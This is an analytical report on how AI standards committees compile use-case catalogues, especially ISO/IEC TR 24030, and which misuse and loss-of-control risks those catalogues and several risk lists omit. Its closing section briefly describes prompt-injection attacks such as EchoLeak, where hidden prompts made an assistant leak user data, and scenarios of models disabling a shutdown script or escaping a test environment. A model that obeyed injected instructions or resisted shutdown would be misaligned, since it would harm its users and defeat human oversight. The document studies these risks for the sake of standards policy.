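# Use-case catalogues in AI standards: who chooses the reference cases, and what is left out

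## How AI standards are written and what use-case catalogues are for

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, a service or the way an organisation works. Companies follow standards to sell across borders, to reassure customers and, in some fields, to show that they comply with the law. The bodies that write standards for artificial intelligence also collect examples of AI systems at work and of ways they can do harm. A use case is a structured description of one application, with its purpose, users, data and setting. A risk scenario describes one way an AI system could lead to harm. A catalogue is a published collection of use cases or risk scenarios that a standards body or regulator compiles for reference.

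Examples matter because general requirements for AI are hard to write without a particular system in mind. If a committee pictures a camera system that detects faulty turbine blades, it will probably ask for training images of every type of blade, a measured rate of missed cracks and an inspector who can overrule the software. If it pictures an AI agent that can log in to other machines over a network and run programs there, it would need to ask which passwords the agent holds, how it treats instructions it finds on a web page, who can stop it halfway through a task, and what happens when a user tells it to break into someone else's server. The requirements for the blade detector would not be wrong for the agent, but they would miss most of what makes it dangerous.

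A reference case is a use case or risk scenario that people writing requirements treat as typical, or as the test to be met. It is unclear how much the published catalogues influence the choice of reference cases, since an engineer can draw one from her own work without ever opening a catalogue.

### The committees and their procedure

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The subcommittee dates from 2017, according to ISO, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021. CEN and CENELEC say it adopts international standards, such as those from SC 42, and writes European ones that support EU law. The US National Institute of Standards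 and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes its own voluntary AI guidance and invites public comment on drafts, but countries do not vote on it.

The members of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, organisations that each represent one country and appoint its experts. National bodies that commit themselves to voting and contributing in a given committee are its participating members. The current rules of ISO/IEC (2026) divide the making of an international standard into these stages, after an optional preliminary one:

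| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Usually a 12-week vote on whether to start | Two-thirds of the participating members voting are in favour, and at least four or five (depending on the committee's size) nominate experts |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it |
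| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote for six weeks on the final text | Same thresholds as at enquiry |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | None |

Whoever proposes a standard nominates the project leader and should try to supply a first draft, or at least an outline, so the working group may start from the proposer's idea of what a typical AI system is and what it is for. The group's experts act in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their countries, but they must be appointed by a national body or a liaison organisation, which is an outside body with a formal link to the committee. A guest can attend at most two meetings. SC 42's liaison organisations include Consumers International and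 the European Trade Union Confederation, as well as industry groups such as MedTech Europe. They can comment, and some can propose new standards, but none can vote.

Someone who thinks a draft ignores a whole class of danger has a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft. Under the ISO/IEC definition, consensus requires that there be no sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to such opposition, and can record the objection and proceed.

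Most outsiders first see a standard at the enquiry stage. According to ISO's guide to voting, national bodies then show the draft to as wide a range of national stakeholders as possible and base their votes on the comments. The committee has to respond to every comment, but by this point it has a complete text based on assumptions about what AI systems are like. A comment that those assumptions are wrong is much harder to act on than one that disputes a number in a single clause. Once the final draft goes out for approval, the committee can't make further technical changes, and late comments wait for the next revision.

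Standards take years to write, and the typical AI system can change a good deal in that time. An ISO or IEC project normally has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to a year. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) put a European standard at roughly three to five years.

### Text that binds and text that explains

Normative text in a standard sets requirements, and informative text explains or illustrates them. Requirements use "shall", and anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet them. Recommendations use "should", and permissions use "may". An example in an informative annex therefore binds nobody, though it might well affect how an auditor reads the clause it illustrates.

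ISO and IEC publish wholly informative documents as technical reports, and SC 42's collection of AI use cases, ISO/IEC TR 24030, is one of them. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a technical report contains no requirements, recommendations or permissions. It is easier to publish than a standard, needing only a simple majority of the participating members who vote in an eight-week ballot. There is no enquiry stage, so a catalogue can be published as a technical report without the round of national comment that a standard goes through. A first edition can stand for up to five years before the committee must review it, and each confirmation can add up to twelve more, although the committee can revise it sooner.

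That light treatment makes sense if a catalogue is only background reading, but less sense if it supplies the reference cases. The rules do link technical reports to standards in one way, by allowing a committee to publish a report that gives the rationale for specific requirements in a related standard. But the rules on technical reports don't require anyone writing a standard to consult one, so a catalogue's existence isn't evidence that anybody used it.

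### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

In the European Union, a standard can acquire legal force that its writers cannot give it. EU product laws state essential requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described this process for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission sends a request to a European standards organisation, a committee there writes the text, and Commission officials check it against the law. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. A firm that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat its product as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers.

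The presumption makes a badly chosen reference case more serious. If the writers had blade inspection in mind, the seller of a very different system might meet every clause and gain the presumption without anyone having examined the danger peculiar to that system. The Commission's check is some protection. Its officials also attend JTC 21 meetings as observers, and in February 2025 they reviewed all the drafts and found, among other problems, technical requirements at the wrong level of detail. But the committee chooses the examples it works from, and the Commission says it cannot interfere in the technical content so long as the text follows the proper procedure and fits the law.

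The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could not satisfy the quality-management article of the EU's AI Act because the two define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice leads an organisation to look at threats to its own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A company could therefore manage risk very well under ISO/IEC 42001 while paying little attention to people outside the company.

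The European standards process has so far produced little for AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late. The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) points out that the standard is not specific to any sector. But people who write a standard for every sector still have to try it out on some reference cases, and the finished text may not show which ones they used.

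### Three kinds of catalogue

People use the word "catalogue" for documents that work quite differently, and leaving something out has a different effect in each.

A collection of applications, such as TR 24030, consists of use cases submitted by contributors, who often build or study the systems they describe. They have good reason to explain what a system is for and how well it works, but little reason to submit a harmful use such as phishing. Such a collection is therefore likely to contain few examples of misuse unless its compilers ask for them, even if no one sets out to exclude them.

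Lists of risks start from the harm, so they can name fraud or sabotage without tying it to any product, which is their main advantage here. But an entry may be too general to test anything against. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models have to deal with four kinds of risk: risks to cybersecurity, risks to fundamental rights, harmful manipulation and "loss of human control". A writer of requirements who has only those words still needs a scenario that specifies the system, its access, what it does and to whom.

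Lists of uses written into law determine who has to comply. One example is the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The CEN-CENELEC business plan described the draft Act's approach as "use case-based". People writing a standard may still think of an application that a technical report omits, but an application missing from the legal list can fall outside the high-risk requirements altogether, however good the standard is. Such a list also suits systems with one fixed purpose better than it suits an agent that both screens job applicants and writes software.

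### Misuse, loss of control and independence

"Misuse" has two senses that are easily confused. It can mean using an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank. It can also mean using a system in a way its provider did not intend, without meaning harm, as when a technician runs the blade detector on a type of blade that was not in the training images.

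The safety engineering term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" mostly suits the technician. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide to including safety in standards, defines it as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, and mentions children and elderly people among the users to consider. The AI Act's definition is similar but also covers interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It is less clear whether either definition covers the fraudster. Fraud is predictable, so the wording could include it. But the term comes from work on accidents with machines and consumer products, and a committee can address it conscientiously without considering malicious use.

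Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses a narrower definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Human oversight is a related but weaker idea. A rule that an inspector must be able to overrule the blade detector deals with wrong answers from the system and assumes that overruling works.

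EU rules mention loss of control among the duties of providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models as of October 2026. It instead points providers to the code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. JTC 21, the European committee with a mandate to write harmonised AI standards, has a request for high-risk systems but no specific request to cover these models.

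An independent participant takes part in standards work without being employed or paid by a firm that would have to comply. ISO uses the word differently. Its guide calls all working group members "independent experts", meaning that they do not speak for their countries. An engineer employed by an AI company is independent only in ISO's sense. The European consumer organisation ANEC more clearly fits the first definition, and its experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in the same committee, is harder to classify because some of those firms will have to comply. People disagree about who should sit on these committees, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU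 standards for AI*, 2026).

### Four decisions between a system and a requirement

An AI system out in the world has to get past several people before it can affect a clause in a standard.

Contributors describe their use cases on a form, and whoever designs that form influences what they report. If it has fields for purpose, data and performance but none for what a hostile user could do, few contributors will add that information, regardless of who employs them.

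Someone then has to submit a case. Contributors need spare time, have to know that the committee is collecting cases, and may have to go through a national body or a liaison organisation. They must also be free to describe the case. A company may be willing to publish a successful pilot project but much less willing to publish the incident that ended another one.

The compilers accept some submissions, merge or shorten others, and drop the rest. The committee then votes on the catalogue as a whole. The ISO/IEC rules on technical reports set voting thresholds but include no test of whether the examples in a report represent how people use or abuse AI.

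Last, someone derives requirements. This may be a different working group or organisation from the one that wrote the catalogue, as when JTC 21 writes standards for EU law with SC 42's reports to hand. Outsiders see less of this decision than of the earlier ones. The European Commission explains that CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies that take part. A researcher can compare a published catalogue with a published standard, but will rarely see the discussions that determined whether one led to the other.

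The finished standard doesn't show which of these people left a scenario out, but the remedy depends on who did. Inviting more independent contributors should help if nobody submitted the case. It will do little if the form had no place to record what they know, or if the people writing the requirements never read the catalogue.

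## The ISO/IEC catalogue: how it was compiled and what it contains

ISO and IEC published TR 24030, SC 42's catalogue of AI use cases, in 2021 and again in 2024, and work on a third edition has begun. A 2019 working draft is also public and still contains the editors' notes, which show more of how the experts compiled the catalogue than either finished edition does. Cases keep their numbers from version to version, so readers can check whether a case was kept in later versions.

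### What the compilers wanted from it

SC 42 set up a study group on use cases at its first plenary meeting, and a working group, WG 4, later took over the collection. In the working draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2019), the British national body says the cases were meant to help shape SC 42's work programme, yield technical requirements that could lead to proposals for new standards, and help frame discussions outside the standards community. The study group's other reasons included reaching new stakeholders and setting up liaisons with organisations that could collect requirements through use cases.

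Given these aims, the cases may affect which standards SC 42 starts. If they do, leaving out a kind of case could mean that a standard is never drafted, so people have no draft to comment on. Both published editions repeat that studying use cases can reveal new technical requirements. IEC's *Understanding the challenges and potential of AI applications*, a news item about the second edition, presents the report as a result of SC 42's efforts to learn what new requirements the use of AI calls for.

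The compilers expected to find those requirements in the market, and hoped that finding them would help put scientific results into practical use. Studying the market is a sensible way to learn what buyers and sellers of AI need from a standard, but it works less well for learning what protection other people need, because the people an AI system could hurt are often not its customers.

It is unclear how much analysis the compilers did. In 2019 the clause for findings, which was to include opportunities for standardisation, was still empty. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2021), has an analysis of the cases for such opportunities, but it begins on page 15 and the case summaries begin on page 16. A three-page annex examines one case in detail, on diagnosing faults in power transformers. Neither appears in the contents list of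 the second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), although its form still has a field for opportunities for future standards. Committee members may well have drawn requirements from the cases without recording how, but the catalogue contains little evidence of this.

### The form

Contributors described their cases on a form, which the compilers designed by drawing on three existing models. ISO/IEC 20547-2 collects use cases for big data and derives requirements from them. IEC 62559 is a method for writing use cases that grew out of work on electricity grids, and IEEE P7003 is a project on bias in algorithms. The compilers also planned to add parts to the form on training, evaluating, running and retraining the system. None of the three models comes from security engineering, where engineers normally begin by asking who might attack a system and what they would want from it.

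The form for contributors had several fields where they could describe hostile users, such as a fraudster exploiting a system. The compilers defined stakeholders as those who can affect the AI system or be affected by it, and their examples included customers, the environment, "negative influencers" and "bad actors". Under assets and values, contributors were to list whatever the system might compromise, such as safety, privacy, fair treatment, competitiveness and reputation. The next field was for threats and vulnerabilities, with suggestions that included bias, incorrect use and new security threats, and a later field was for societal concerns.

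The form had a place for hostile use, so the lack of one can't explain a gap in this catalogue. Its layout may still have mattered. Bad actors are mentioned only in a separate list of definitions. On the blank form itself, contributors saw just the word "Stakeholders" next to an empty box, and anyone who didn't turn back to the definitions would probably have listed customers and users. The box for societal concerns also had a line for the UN Sustainable Development Goals that the system would help to achieve. Asking for concerns and benefits in the same place is likely to produce some answers of the wrong kind.

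The compilers revised the form for the second edition and added a field for trustworthiness considerations. Judging by the contents list, they gave this field more explanation than any other. But 51 of the edition's 81 cases date from before the revision.

### Where the cases came from

The compilers listed the kinds of source they would accept: peer-reviewed papers, patents, reports or presentations by "renowned AI experts", good company white papers, and public sources with enough detail. People write most of these documents to show that something works. A patent has to describe a useful invention, and companies usually write white papers to sell something. Incident reports, court judgments and complaints from the public are not on the list. The compilers added that other credible sources might be acceptable, so a contributor could have based a case on a police report about AI-assisted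 fraud, though nothing in the list would have suggested doing so.

They also gave guidance on choosing cases that would cover the most important application areas and the most relevant AI technologies. Contributors could consider whether a system learns from data, how autonomous it is, how far people can verify and understand what it does, its impact on society and the environment, and its technical architecture. The guidance does not list how badly a system could fail or how easily someone could misuse it. Considering autonomy or impact could have led a contributor to a dangerous case, but a contributor could also address impact with a system that reduces traffic jams.

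By 2019 the working group had 61 cases from experts put forward by the national bodies of Canada, China, Germany, India, Ireland and Japan. The British body had helped define the purpose of the exercise but does not appear among the contributors at that point. A quarter of the cases were in manufacturing. Seven of the draft's 24 application domains had no cases: construction, defence, energy, knowledge management, law, low-resource communities, and media and entertainment. Contributors could choose "social networks" to describe how a system is deployed, but none did, although social networks are an obvious place to look for manipulation by AI.

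The experts had also drawn up a list of applications from the top down, using a white paper on AI, and it is bolder than the collected cases. In 2019 it included electronic warfare, judicial recommendations, and video surveillance with crime risk prediction. Electronic warfare was still on the list in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2023), the final ballot text of the second edition, which describes it as an autonomous pilot with cloud support. It appears there under security because the compilers had by then dropped defence as a domain. They noted that the collected cases would not necessarily cover every application on the list. The compilers could evidently list a military use themselves, but a full use case needed someone to submit it.

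Some entries read like the company material they probably came from. The contributor of a customer-service chatbot reported, without stating the currency, that it handled 90% of online customer service at the retailer JD.com and saved the company over 100 million a year in labour costs. Another contributor named the "Cerebra" platform as the way to make better adhesives. The compilers later toned some of this down. The "IFLYTEK intelligent marking system" of 2021 became "an intelligent marking system" in 2024, and the "WebioMed clinical decision support system" also lost its brand name. This editing makes the catalogue more neutral in tone, but readers can less easily see who has an interest in a case.

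The editing also appears to have been light, at least in 2019. The entry for a hotel-booking recommender listed its domain as healthcare. The entry on designing mechanical parts opened with a passage credited to Wikipedia, and most of the challenges it listed were those of a robot arm that picks up household objects, including the need to limit the robot's speed and force. Slips in a working draft don't deserve much weight, but these suggest that nobody had yet checked whether the answers in the entries made sense.

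### What contributors wrote about harm

The 61 summaries in the 2019 draft each have a heading for societal concerns. What contributors put there falls into four groups:

| Answer under "societal concerns" | Cases |
|---|---|
| Names a concern | 19 |
| States only a benefit | 22 |
| "None", "not applicable" or the like | 8 |
| Blank or "to be determined" | 12 |

Of the 61 entries, 42 name no concern and 19 do, though a few could be classified differently. One of the 19 came from a contributor who inferred people's journeys from mobile phone data and mentioned the risk of disclosing personal information only to say that anonymisation minimises it. Moving that entry would not change the overall result much.

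The benefits listed sometimes have little to do with the question. Six entries, including one for a system for drilling oil wells faster, use the same sentence about how sustainable industries and scientific research help sustainable development. The contributor of the JD.com chatbot wrote that it frees workers from repetitive work but did not mention what those workers would do next.

Most of the concerns that contributors named are about mistakes or jobs. Seven entries deal mainly with wrong or unexplained outputs, such as food scanner results that lead to false accusations against a milk seller. Five are about jobs, including one about insurance agents who may have to retrain. Three are about privacy, one is about the ethics of analysing social media posts, and one is about keeping people and animals safe from a moving robot arm.

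The remaining two answers bear most directly on misuse and loss of control. The contributor of case 9, on trucks that drive in close convoy with only the first driver in charge, wrote that someone could hack and hijack a long-haul truck and that this "poses great danger". The contributor of case 61, on a museum guide robot with functions modelled on consciousness, worried that the robot might act in ways people consider unethical. Each answer is no more than a few lines long, but they show that a contributor could use the form to raise hostile use, or unwelcome behaviour by the system, while describing an ordinary application.

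The draft's annex reproduces the forms in full, including the field for threats and vulnerabilities. The first form describes an AI system that explains its findings in genomic medicine, and its contributor listed doctors, researchers and patients as stakeholders. Under threats and vulnerabilities, the contributor entered late updates to the system's knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and the graph's huge size, which are both maintenance problems. The contributor mentioned nobody who might tamper with the graph or try to obtain patients' genetic data, and left the field for standardisation opportunities empty. This is only one form out of 61, so it shows that the prompt about threats did not always draw an answer about attackers, but not how often that happened.

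### One entry in detail: credit scoring

Case 27 is a system for scoring loan applicants from "know your customer" data, the information a bank collects when it checks a new customer's identity. In 2019 it was a proof of concept. It was meant to give every applicant, including people with no credit history, a risk score in real time, and then to offer loans "on appropriate terms".

In outline, the developers feed details the bank already holds, such as the applicant's age, self-reported income, type of occupation and reason for borrowing, into a non-linear model that can pick up combinations of features. For example, an occupation might count differently for a young applicant than for an older one. The model then produces a score. The contributor listed two difficulties. Data from remote rural areas can be noisy or incomplete and need cleaning first, and the models take a lot of computing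 power to train. Under societal concerns, the contributor wrote, "We don't see any societal concerns if it is used."

The system could help people without a credit history, who often can't borrow at all, because a lender who can score them might be willing to lend. But it is hard to accept that it raises no concerns. Age is one of the inputs, and occupation can stand in for sex or social class. A model that combines features in complicated ways also makes it difficult to tell applicants why they were rejected. If the data are worst for rural customers, the errors will probably affect them most, but the contributor treated this purely as a data-cleaning problem. The AI Act also treats credit scoring as high-risk.

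The system could also be misused. Applicants report their own income and have a reason to exaggerate it, and a dishonest broker who worked out what raises the score could coach hundreds of them. A lender could use the scores to find people desperate enough to accept very bad terms. These risks can be inferred from the contributor's description, and the form had fields for recording them.

A standards writer who used case 27 as a reference case would see a reason to write requirements for handling missing data and perhaps for computing resources, but not for discrimination, explaining refusals or false applications. The case was still in the catalogue in 2021 but had been removed by 2024, apparently because it was only a proof of concept. Another lending case, "Loan in 7 minutes", remains.

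### From 187 submissions to 81 cases

The first edition contained all 132 cases that experts had submitted between July 2018 and November 2019. The compilers had collected 187 by the end of June 2022, but included only the 81 in operation in the second edition. Of these, 51 came from the original 132 and 30 from the 55 newer cases.

| Version | Cases | Healthcare | Manufacturing | Transportation | Security |
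|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working draft, 2019 | 61 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| First edition, 2021 | 132 | 29 | 22 | 7 | 5 |
| Second edition, 2024 | 81 | 20 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

The compilers regrouped some domains along the way, so small differences between the rows mean little.

The rule usefully keeps out systems that have only been proposed. The 2019 draft had at least one, a tool for checking translations, whose contributor wrote about what "we aim to build". Operators of systems in daily use should also have learned more about what goes wrong than they would from a laboratory demonstration.

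But the rule that a system must be in operation also excludes several kinds of case that matter here. Most loss-of-control scenarios fail the test because they haven't happened yet. A system that its owner switched off after it hurt someone also fails, and the 2019 form had no status for it, only prototype, proof of concept and in operation. A phishing tool that criminals use every day is in operation in the ordinary sense, but the criminals won't submit it, and an outsider would struggle to fill in the fields about training and performance.

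The compilers do not seem to have rechecked the status of the older cases. Contributors had marked 19 of the 61 cases in the 2019 draft as in operation, and the 2024 edition keeps exactly those 19. Possibly none of the other 42 went into service in the meantime, but it seems more likely that the compilers relied on what contributors had written years earlier. If so, "in operation" means that a system was in operation when someone submitted it, and a prototype that later became a widely used product would be missing.

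The cases that dropped out were also more likely to include a societal concern. In 2019, contributors had named one for 16 of the 42 cases that dropped out (38%), compared with three of the 19 that remained (16%). Those three concerns were stress for stock traders wrongly flagged for fraud, employees who might feel demoralised by training recommendations, and a phone camera whose errors might lead to racial prejudice or privacy problems. With so few cases, the gap could be due to chance, and contributors may have added concerns when the compilers revised the entries. Another plausible explanation is that someone describing a research project has little to lose by discussing what might go wrong, whereas someone describing a product on sale might have to explain the answer to customers.

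The truck convoy and the museum robot were both removed, and theirs were the only two summaries to mention hijacking or unethical behaviour by a machine as a societal concern. A self-driving aircraft tug, airport baggage truck, roadworks vehicle and train were also removed, as was a 2021 case entitled "Application of strong artificial intelligence". A rule about maturity could have this effect without anyone intending it, because it tends to remove the most autonomous systems, which developers are still testing.

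One odd exception is case 134, titled "Symptom assessment (hypothetical)" in the 2024 edition. "Hypothetical" may refer only to some detail of the case. But if it describes the whole system, as it seems to, the compilers were willing to include an imagined case when they found it useful, and could also include an imagined misuse.

### What the closing date left out

The compilers stopped taking submissions in June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The final ballot on the second edition ran from 28 November 2023 to 23 January 2024. The edition was published in April 2024, when its newest case was almost two years old.

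The catalogue therefore predates mass-market general-purpose chat assistants and the AI agents that followed them. It includes chatbots for banks and shops, but their contributors built each one for a single job in one organisation and could reasonably describe its users and purpose in a few lines. The form would be much harder to complete for a system that millions of people use for whatever they like. The first edition had a case on "better human-computer interaction with advanced language models", number 100, but it was among the cases the compilers left out of the second edition, where no title mentions language models.

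A third edition could fix this. The revision began on 15 April 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project page of the German national body, DIN. In June 2026 DIN still listed it as an approved work item, meaning it had not reached the committee stage. ISO/IEC's *Technologies de l'information — Intelligence artificielle (IA) — Cas pratiques* gives the same one-sentence scope as before: a collection of representative use cases of AI applications in a variety of domains.

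### The 81 cases by domain and by title

The compilers asked for submissions instead of sampling the AI systems in use, so the mix of cases depends on who responded and may not be representative. Healthcare accounts for 20 of the 81 cases, almost a quarter. Manufacturing has 10, transportation 7, education and financial technology 6 each, and information and communications technology 5. Online commerce, the public sector, and "work and life" have 4 each, and agriculture has 3. Digital marketing, knowledge management, media and security have 2 each, and energy, home robotics, insurance and law have 1 each. Because law and orthopaedic insoles have one case each, a committee that used these counts as a guide to where AI matters would give them about equal attention.

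No title among the 81 describes misuse of an AI system or a loss of control over one. The five cases that concern wrongdoing or misbehaviour all use AI to detect it: collusion in stock trading, false medical claims, malware, pickpockets in a crowd, and misbehaviour in the messages that vehicles exchange with each other and their surroundings. The turbine-blade inspector of the previous section closely resembles case 4, which has been in every version, but no title resembles the networked agent. None mentions recruitment, another high-risk use under the AI Act.

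Counting titles is a crude method, as some of the older entries show. Case 9, "AI components for vehicle platooning on public roads", mentions hijacking, but its title doesn't. "Behavioural and sentiment analytics", another case from 2019, is about watching people on camera and inferring whether they have "malevolent intentions". Conversely, "Robot consciousness" concerns a robot that showed tourists around a museum, though its title suggests a machine beyond human control.

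The count of titles therefore shows only that no case in the current edition is about misuse or loss of control. Contributors may well mention misuse under threats and vulnerabilities or under trustworthiness, particularly in an entry on surveillance. But a passing remark that someone could hack a truck gives someone writing requirements too little to work with.

### A second look by security experts

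SC 27, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for information security, went back over the catalogue to look for dangers and prepared a separate technical report, TR 27563, on security and privacy in AI use cases. The report, published in May 2023, covers all 132 cases from the first edition (ISO/IEC, 2023).

The analysts treated security and privacy separately because the two can call for different analyses. For each, they set out to cover an overall assessment, concerns, risks, controls that might reduce those risks, ways to gain assurance that the controls work, and plans. *ISO/IEC TR 27563*, a summary by the information-security consultancy IsecT, explains that they worked through related groups of cases and presented the results in bar charts, followed by tables in a standard format. They also wrote four new use cases.

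TR 24030 refers readers to TR 27563, noting that the analysts who wrote it worked independently of the contributors and do not necessarily share their views. This independence is limited, since the analysts had not submitted the cases but may have worked for companies that sell AI. Still, in TR 24030 the person who submits a system also judges its dangers, as with the credit scorer, while in TR 27563 someone else does. The analysts also added four cases, which suggests that they found the existing collection insufficient for their purpose.

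The exercise fills only part of the gap, however. Security analysis usually covers how an outsider could get into a system, corrupt it or steal its data, so it would include the hijacked truck. It does not necessarily cover what the rightful owner could do with a system that works perfectly, such as using credit scores to pick out vulnerable borrowers. Privacy analysis would catch some of that. Neither would catch loss of control unless an attacker caused it. The outline of TR 27563 has the same headings for each group of cases, and none of them is for misuse by the owner or loss of control.

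The two catalogues also no longer cover the same cases. TR 27563 covers the 2021 cases, 81 of which are no longer in TR 24030 (which, by coincidence, now contains 81 cases). The 30 newer cases have had no such analysis. Readers also have to know about TR 27563 and obtain it separately, so a standards writer who consults only TR 24030 still sees only the contributor's account of the threats. IsecT's entire commentary on TR 27563 is "Cue tumbleweed ...", which may mean that few people noticed the report, or only that IsecT had nothing to add.

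### Should a list of applications include harms?

Someone who worked on the catalogue could fairly reply to this criticism that TR 24030 is a list of what people use AI for, so it need not cover risk, which SC 42 can deal with in other documents. The scope supports this reply, since it mentions only applications, and the compilers state that including a case is not an endorsement of it.

That is a reasonable defence of the titles, and the lack of an entry called "Phishing with a chatbot" is not a sign of carelessness.

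It works less well for the contents of the entries. The compilers wanted to know about bad actors, threats and societal concerns, and put fields for them on the form. In 2019 the German national body suggested adding concerns that experts or the media had reported about each use, together with measures to address them, and gave the example of face recognition for automatic payment in supermarkets. Reported concerns would then have appeared even where a contributor had written "none". In a note from that time, the editors left the idea for later study. The second edition has a useful general clause on societal concerns that affect many use cases, but the clause does not cover what critics have said about any one of them.

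Harm can be described in the same kind of document. Software engineers have long written "misuse cases", which use much the same format as use cases to set out what a hostile person wants from a system, what access they have and what they do step by step. The compilers could put a misuse case beside an ordinary entry. For example, they could pair the entry on credit scoring with one about a broker with a hundred false applications, and both would fit under financial technology.

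The reply is weakest when judged against the catalogue's own aims. Varied and accurate cases would be enough if they only illustrated what AI can do. But they are also a source of requirements, so what they leave out matters, because it is hard to derive a requirement to withstand attacks from a case that doesn't include one. SC 42 could accept that limitation and identify dangers from other sources, but people writing requirements would then need to consult a second list alongside the catalogue.

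## Which risk lists name misuse and loss of control

Standards writers who find little about hostile use in the ISO/IEC catalogue can turn to risk lists instead, and are likely to come across five of them.

In the United States, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, gives voluntary guidance on systems that generate text, images and other content. An online guide, *NIST AI 600-1*, listed no changes to it and no extension for AI agents by early 2026. In the EU, providers of the most advanced models can sign a code of practice whose safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers the risks they must look for. China's list is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which replaced version 2.0 a year after that version's release in September 2025. TC260, a committee under the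 national internet regulator, also writes many of the country's technical AI standards. The framework is not mandatory, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow.

The other two lists come from outside government. OWASP (2025), a non-profit community of software security specialists, drew on hundreds of experts to list its ten main risks of AI agents. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds tests for AI, published version 1.0 of AILuminate in 2024, with hazard categories for grading chatbots' answers.

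### The lists side by side

In the table, "scenario" means that the compilers describe who or what causes the harm and roughly how. "Heading" means that they only name the danger.

| List | Entries | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Generative AI Profile (2024) | 12 | Scenarios, including attackers who hide instructions in text that an AI system will read | None; NIST leaves out "speculative risks" of future systems |
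| EU code of practice (2025) | 4 that every provider must assess, plus others it identifies | Headings: weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Heading, with a definition; providers write the scenarios |
| TC260, Framework 2.0 (2025) | Nearly 30 | Scenarios, including terrorists who obtain weapons knowledge | Heading, with a warning about future self-aware AI |
| TC260, Framework 3.0 (2026) | More than 28 | Scenarios, including attackers who direct complex cyberattacks in plain language | Scenarios: models that disable a shutdown script, or break out of a test and enter real systems |
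| OWASP, agentic applications (2025) | 10 | Scenarios, mostly attackers who turn an agent against its owner | Heading: "Rogue Agents" |
| MLCommons, AILuminate 1.0 (2024) | 12 | Headings, including violent crime and indiscriminate weapons | None |

The number of entries in a list is a poor guide to what it covers. The EU code has the fewest entries but includes loss of control, while the NIST and MLCommons lists each have three times as many and omit it.

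### Misuse

All five publishers cover misuse, but they have different people in mind.

NIST takes the broadest view of misuse. It traces many risks to "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans (adversarial or not)", which covers both the fraudster with a chatbot and the technician who runs the blade detector on the wrong blades. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping six of its 12 entries under misuse. One of the six, on how people and AI systems interact, fits loosely, because it is mainly about users who trust a system too much or become attached to it. Some of the others are specific enough to work from. A standards writer could easily base a test on the information security entry, which describes how an attacker can plant instructions in material that an AI system will later retrieve. NIST notes that researchers have used this method to steal data and run malicious code on a remote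 machine.

OWASP's experts also describe attackers who exploit an agent. They link several entries to real cases, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak its user's data. In their "Tool Misuse" entry, the agent itself uses a legitimate tool destructively. None of the ten entries is about an owner who tells his own agent to defraud people. The SC 27 analysts' outline had the same gap, probably in both cases because security specialists usually work for the owner.

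MLCommons testers send prompts to a chatbot and grade its answers, so they treat the user as the threat and an answer that helps the user commit a crime as the hazard. This covers someone who asks for a convincing fake letter from a bank. But if an agent writes the letter, finds the addresses and sends it ten thousand times, most of the harm comes from actions that the testers don't grade.

Version 3.0 of TC260's list uses separate Chinese words for mistaken use, abuse and malicious use, so readers are less likely to confuse the three. Version 2.0 is easier to misread. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This warning is about terrorists learning how to build weapons, which is misuse. Anyone searching the lists for "loss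 of control" would put it in the wrong category.

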